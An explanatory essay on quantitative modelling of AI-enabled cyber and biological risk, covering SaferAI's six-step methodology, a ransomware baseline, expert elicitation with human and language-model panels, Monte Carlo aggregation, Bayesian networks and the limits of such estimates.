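An insurer that covered all these losses would look first at the expected yearly harm, because it would need at least $8 million more in premiums each year to break even. It would also have to consider the very large losses, but these might need less attention, because European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and a billion-dollar success would happen only about once in 420 years.

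A security agency would probably start with the last row. An agency responsible for 20 similar scenarios, each expected once in 420 years, would expect one such event about every 21 years, compared with every 63 years without AI. It would also want to know which inputs had changed. Here AI helps intruders get from the office network to the plant, so the agency could tell companies to separate the two.

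The average of $5 million has to include the rare disasters. If 1 success in 1,000 costs at least $1 billion, those cases alone add at least $1 million to the average. If they averaged $10 billion, they would add $10 million, so the overall average could not be $5 million. An analyst who takes her average from ordinary incidents can easily leave the disasters out, because her records probably contain none.

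### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has turned the formula into a procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Select a small set of scenarios to represent the wider threat.
2. Build a model of each scenario, consisting of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack and the damage from a success.
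3. Estimate each of these factors without AI to get a baseline.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that serve as evidence of how much AI would help.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be at different values of its indicator.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the scenario's total risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.

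The team selected scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The team removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and attacks that it expected AI to help with very little. It also favoured attacks that had been common in the past, which makes the risk easier to estimate but could exclude the most novel uses of AI. For example, experts told the team that an AI agent might one day attack self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. Murray and colleagues think that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. A 12-month horizon is reasonable for an insurer writing annual policies, but less so for a developer about to publish a model's weights.

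The models separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster. The steps in each attack come from the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK, and the models include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

It also had to decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a benchmark. But if a step is too narrow, each expert may imagine a different way of completing it, and the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen. If experts are instead asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network by any means, they at least all estimate the same outcome.

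### What a baseline consists of

The most fully documented baseline concerns ransomware. In this scenario, a criminal group of about ten people, with about $1 million, attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. It copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are 10 such groups, each group attacks 200 companies a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected harm of about $102 million a year.

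Some of these inputs have a reasonable basis in data. The team took the $650,000 recovery cost from a survey by the security company Sophos and added $165,000 for ransoms, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Lost business and repairs therefore account for about four-fifths of the harm, which a government would miss if it counted only ransom payments.

The number of groups is much less certain. The team assumed that the three largest ransomware operations had 150 affiliates each and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. It then assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups and narrowed them to the ones in the scenario, estimating 1 to 40 groups. If the other inputs stay the same, the yearly harm could be from about $10 million to $410 million.

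The team also compared its numbers with what is known about criminals' incomes. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seems plausible. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business collected that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million.

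This check is useful because it could have failed. If the team had assumed 2,000 attacks per group, the worldwide total would have come to $6 billion. But the agreement with Chainalysis doesn't test the number of groups, which is the least certain input. Doubling that number would double both the groups' total income and their total membership, so the income per person, and therefore the worldwide figure, would stay the same.

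An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether this review would catch errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model and gave it to one reviewer, warning him that some of the numbers might be false. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three and conclude that the process works, at least for cyber risks. The result is encouraging but rather weak. The team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, which the reviewer called "probably a little high", suggesting 60%. It had also raised the chance of gaining an administrator's permissions from 70% to 90%, which he also thought a little high. Together, the two changes would have more than doubled the attack's chance of success. A reviewer who had received no warning might well have accepted both.

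### Asking experts what AI would change

No records show how much a model with a given ability helps a given criminal, so the team asked experts to infer it from benchmarks. From about two dozen cyber benchmarks, the team chose Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had paid bounties. Most of the others had unrealistic formats, such as multiple-choice questions, or used a language model to score the answers.

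For each factor, the experts saw several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They imagined an AI system that could reliably do one of these tasks and everything easier, but mostly failed at anything harder, then estimated the factor for criminals with full access to that system. The team encouraged them to consider what else such a system could probably do, because breaking into a company requires different work from solving a competition puzzle.

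The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, a modified form of the Delphi study. The letters stand for its four stages:

- Investigate: each expert studies the scenario and makes estimates alone, with written reasons.
- Discuss: the experts see one another's answers and talk about the largest disagreements.
- Estimate: each expert gives a second, private estimate.
- Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates.

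The experts don't have to agree or even change their minds. This reduces the pressure to follow the most confident person in the discussion, and any remaining disagreement helps show how uncertain the estimate is.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in the range. In the worked example, she might say that intruders with AI would reach the plant's systems between 25% and 60% of the time, with a best guess of 40%, and that she is 80% sure of the range. Giving the extremes first makes her consider how widely the answer could vary before she settles on a number. She also states her confidence because people mean different things by "plausible". If a colleague gave the same range but was only 60% sure of it, the organisers would treat his estimate as less certain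 than hers.

The procedure takes a lot of work. The ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and then make them again after the discussion. To reduce the work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could hardly improve them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part.

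### Combining the estimates

Experts usually report the value they think most likely, but multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the average risk. The most likely number of ransomware groups is 10, but the range extends much further above 10 than below it. One standard formula, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities without a natural upper limit, estimates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing the total by six. If 1 and 40 were the outer limits, the average would be 13.5 groups, and the expected harm would be 35% higher than the result of multiplying the most likely values.

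The team therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer turns each expert's answers into a distribution, which gives more weight to values the expert considers more likely. It then draws one value for each factor, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this many times. In the worked example, one draw might be 25 attempts, step probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and $4 million per success, which gives a yearly harm of $6 million. Another might be 40 attempts, probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and $7 million per success, which gives about $50 million. After thousands of draws, the analyst can state how often the result exceeded a given limit.

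In each draw, the computer takes all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, and another expects 40 with a 10% chance. They expect 0.2 and 4 successes a year, which average 2.1. If the computer mixed their answers, it would often pair one expert's high number with the other's low one, and the average would fall to 1.5. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the possibility that an expert who is pessimistic about everything is right.

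The simulated range shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Even if everyone knew that the criminals in the worked example made 20 attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success, about 44% of years would pass without a success. An insurer that took the range as a forecast of next year's claims would therefore underestimate how bad the year could be. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates the total risk where rare disasters cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling these separately.

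### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The table shows how the estimated yearly harm in each of the nine scenarios changes from the baseline if attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI systems of late 2025.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small and medium-sized organisations | Email fraud that redirects the payment of an invoice | Rises, the largest increase |
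| One to three criminals | Organisations with valuable data | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion | Rises |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing to steal passwords for sale | Rises |
| Group of about ten criminals | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Rises |
| Group of about ten criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Ransomware | Rises |
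| Group of about ten criminals | Large companies | Ransomware | Falls |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity supplier | Sabotage | Rises |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Major electricity supplier | Sabotage | Rises |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Falls |

An increase in seven of nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The largest increase is for the lone amateur, but AI doesn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. This is a reason to question developers' emphasis on low-skilled attackers in their cyber thresholds.

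None of the four factors accounts for most of the change across the scenarios. The team measured each factor's share with Shapley values, a method of dividing a joint result among its causes. When the factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the worked example, attempts rise 1.5-fold and the chance of success doubles, so attempts account for 37% of the increase and the chance of success for 63%. The number of attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of the nine models. The simulated experts attributed this partly to the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

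The team also compared small and large targets to see whether AI lets criminals attack bigger victims. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For electricity suppliers, the number of attackers grew more at the large company, while successful attacks grew more at the small one.

### Language models as experts

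The nine human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect, with instructions to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans' and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each estimated 70% too low, the total would be about 97% too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times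 that of the simulated experts.

The instructions may explain part of this difference. One of the five specialists has a stated bias towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another is risk-averse. The methodology paper's prompts include a statement that the language model has been overconfident in the past, and they instruct it to account for "real-world friction", such as the time people spend correcting an AI system's errors. In the two scenarios where harm fell, the simulated experts explained that current AI tools would cause friction and could mislead the attackers, but they may have been repeating the prompt.

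Murray and colleagues suggest that the shape of the estimates is another cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be as low as 1 or as high as 40, with an average of 13.5. If the simulated experts' best guess with AI is 11, with a range of 8 to 14, their average is 11. Their best guess is higher than the baseline's, but the calculated risk falls because the average is lower. The results therefore don't support the claim that AI makes spies or large-scale extortionists less dangerous.

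The human experts weren't always consistent either. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave identical estimates for every task, however difficult. Some widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group, as one might hope, but others hardly did. The average of their estimates for total risk was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a fairly small number of very high values had a large effect on it. The experts were also less certain about more capable AI systems.

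The latest scores in the study date from October 2025. A year later, OpenAI's Astra was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a hardened browser, so the study's risk estimates for late-2025 systems are probably a poor guide to the risk from current ones. The team also estimated the total risk from an AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks, and it was much higher. These estimates may be closer to the present situation, but the human experts were least certain about them.

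### An estimate for biological risk

Biological attacks are harder to model this way because there have been very few to calculate a baseline from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

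By the formula, an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, so even such a small percentage matters. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. A government can use this estimate to compare the benefit of these measures with their cost.

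Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level on the test only after 2030, but later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. This doesn't show that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The experts were estimating the risk in a world that most of them thought was several years away, and they may have assumed that an AI with this ability would also be better at other things. The laboratory trial gives another reason for doubt, because novices with language models did no better than those without.

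Other researchers start from trial results rather than test scores. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science students who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. This indicator is much closer to the actual threat than a written test, but measuring it requires an expensive trial, and the result may be out of date within months.

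### Bayesian networks and probabilistic risk assessment

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Arrows run from a benchmark score to the factors it informs, and from each step of the attack to the next. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst enters the model's benchmark score and the computer recalculates everything that depends on it.

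A network can also represent alternative routes. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw and an independent 20% chance of getting in with a stolen password. If she can try both, her chance is 44%. If the first attempt would alert the defenders, she has to choose, and her chance is at most 30%. Adding the two probabilities would give 50%, which is too high in both cases.

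The main advantage of Bayesian networks is that they can handle dependence. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the analyst can add skill as a node with an arrow to each of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also recommends these networks for setting cyber thresholds, because they can combine different kinds of evidence and be updated as more arrives. But every arrow requires more estimates from experts, and SaferAI left many arrows out. Its networks give the overall chance of success, but not the chance that an attacker who completes one step will complete another. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although an easier crime will presumably attract more criminals.

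Probabilistic risk assessment, a broader practice from nuclear engineering, can include Bayesian networks. The analyst identifies what could go wrong, traces the sequences of events that lead to harm, and estimates their likelihood and severity. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for AI. According to Murray and colleagues, their version begins with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and works through these systematically to find hazards. To estimate likelihood, it multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse.

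Wisakanto and colleagues place the results in broad bands, each spanning at least a factor of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. This suits poorly understood threats, because experts who disagree on whether a probability is 2% or 5% may still agree on the band. But bands can hide important changes. With a boundary at 1 in 1,000, the increase from 0.0008 to 0.0024 in the worked example would cross into a higher band, while a much larger increase, from 0.0012 to 0.009, would not.

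The adapted risk assessment is therefore better for finding threats and comparing very different ones, while a Bayesian network is better for examining a single scenario and deciding which step to defend. Murray and colleagues object that the systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own way of selecting scenarios avoids this problem but depends more on what analysts already expect. A government with enough staff could run the systematic search first and build networks only for the scenarios in the highest bands.

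### Whether the numbers are worth having

The benchmarks are perhaps the weakest part of the cyber models. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive people, yet the largest increase was for email fraud, which depends on deception. The simulated experts had to use an AI system's skill at technical tasks to guess how well it would write fraudulent emails to an accounts department.

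The models also have to reduce a benchmark result to the hardest task an AI system can do, although real systems don't succeed in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, one OpenAI system found the flaws in five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This method credited the system with twelve tasks it hadn't done and left out the three hardest it had. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, and any single score would lose some detail, but an attacker may need to do only one of the hard tasks.

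The small number of experts is also a serious problem. Only nine of 43 people agreed to take part, and those who had time to make 50 estimates may differ from those who didn't. A larger panel would reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of errors the experts share, such as believing that a benchmark measures more than it does.

Some of the simplifications push the estimates in opposite directions. The cyber models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system, which overstates the risk if a developer's safeguards work. They also overstate it by assuming that defenders don't improve their defences in response. They understate the risk if success attracts more criminals than the experts allowed for. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

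An estimate such as $102 million can look far more exact than it is. A company could also choose its inputs to get the total it wanted, and a board that would have questioned a plain assertion might accept a table of probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons within and between scenarios may help people set priorities. Even these comparisons need care, because the shape of the simulated experts' ranges could turn an increase into a decrease.

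The best reply to these objections is that a judgement without numbers depends on the same assumptions. A company that concludes that its model doesn't "meaningfully" increase the risk of cyberattacks must have assumed something about how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If it doesn't write these assumptions down, nobody else can check them. Two reviewers who disagree about the worked example's total of $12 million can go through its steps and find that they disagree only about the chance of reaching the plant's systems. They could then look for evidence on that.

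The American nuclear industry had a similar argument. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its methods and its treatment of uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor equipment failure that operators' mistakes made worse. WASH-1400 had found that sequences of this kind contributed more to the risk than the dramatic pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Although its probabilities were disputable, estimating them had directed attention to the kind of accident that later happened.

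The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, whereas the cyber models rely on opinion for nearly everything AI changes. Attackers also look for the weakest part of a safety plan, which reactors don't do. And experts can accept every number in a model but disagree with its total, because they think it leaves out something important, such as governments intervening once losses become very large. An organiser could detect this by also asking the experts for the total directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. A large difference between their estimate and the model's would be a reason to re-examine the model before trusting either.

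One advantage of numerical predictions is that they can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage hardly changes, analysts will know to revise the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase could fit almost any result. One of the ransomware models predicts that each group will carry out many more attacks once AI can do every BountyBench task, and the increase should be large enough for companies that track attackers to notice. Such an increase may be difficult to attribute to AI, because AI systems, criminals and defences are all changing at once. The team therefore also hopes to publish predictions before trials that compare people working with and without AI.

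An assessor can use a model to decide what to investigate. In the worked example, the expected yearly harm is $12 million. It would be $6 million if AI didn't help intruders reach the plant's systems, and $8 million if AI helped them but attracted no new attackers. The assessor should therefore probably test how much the AI system helps intruders reach the plant's systems before spending money on a better estimate of how many people would try.
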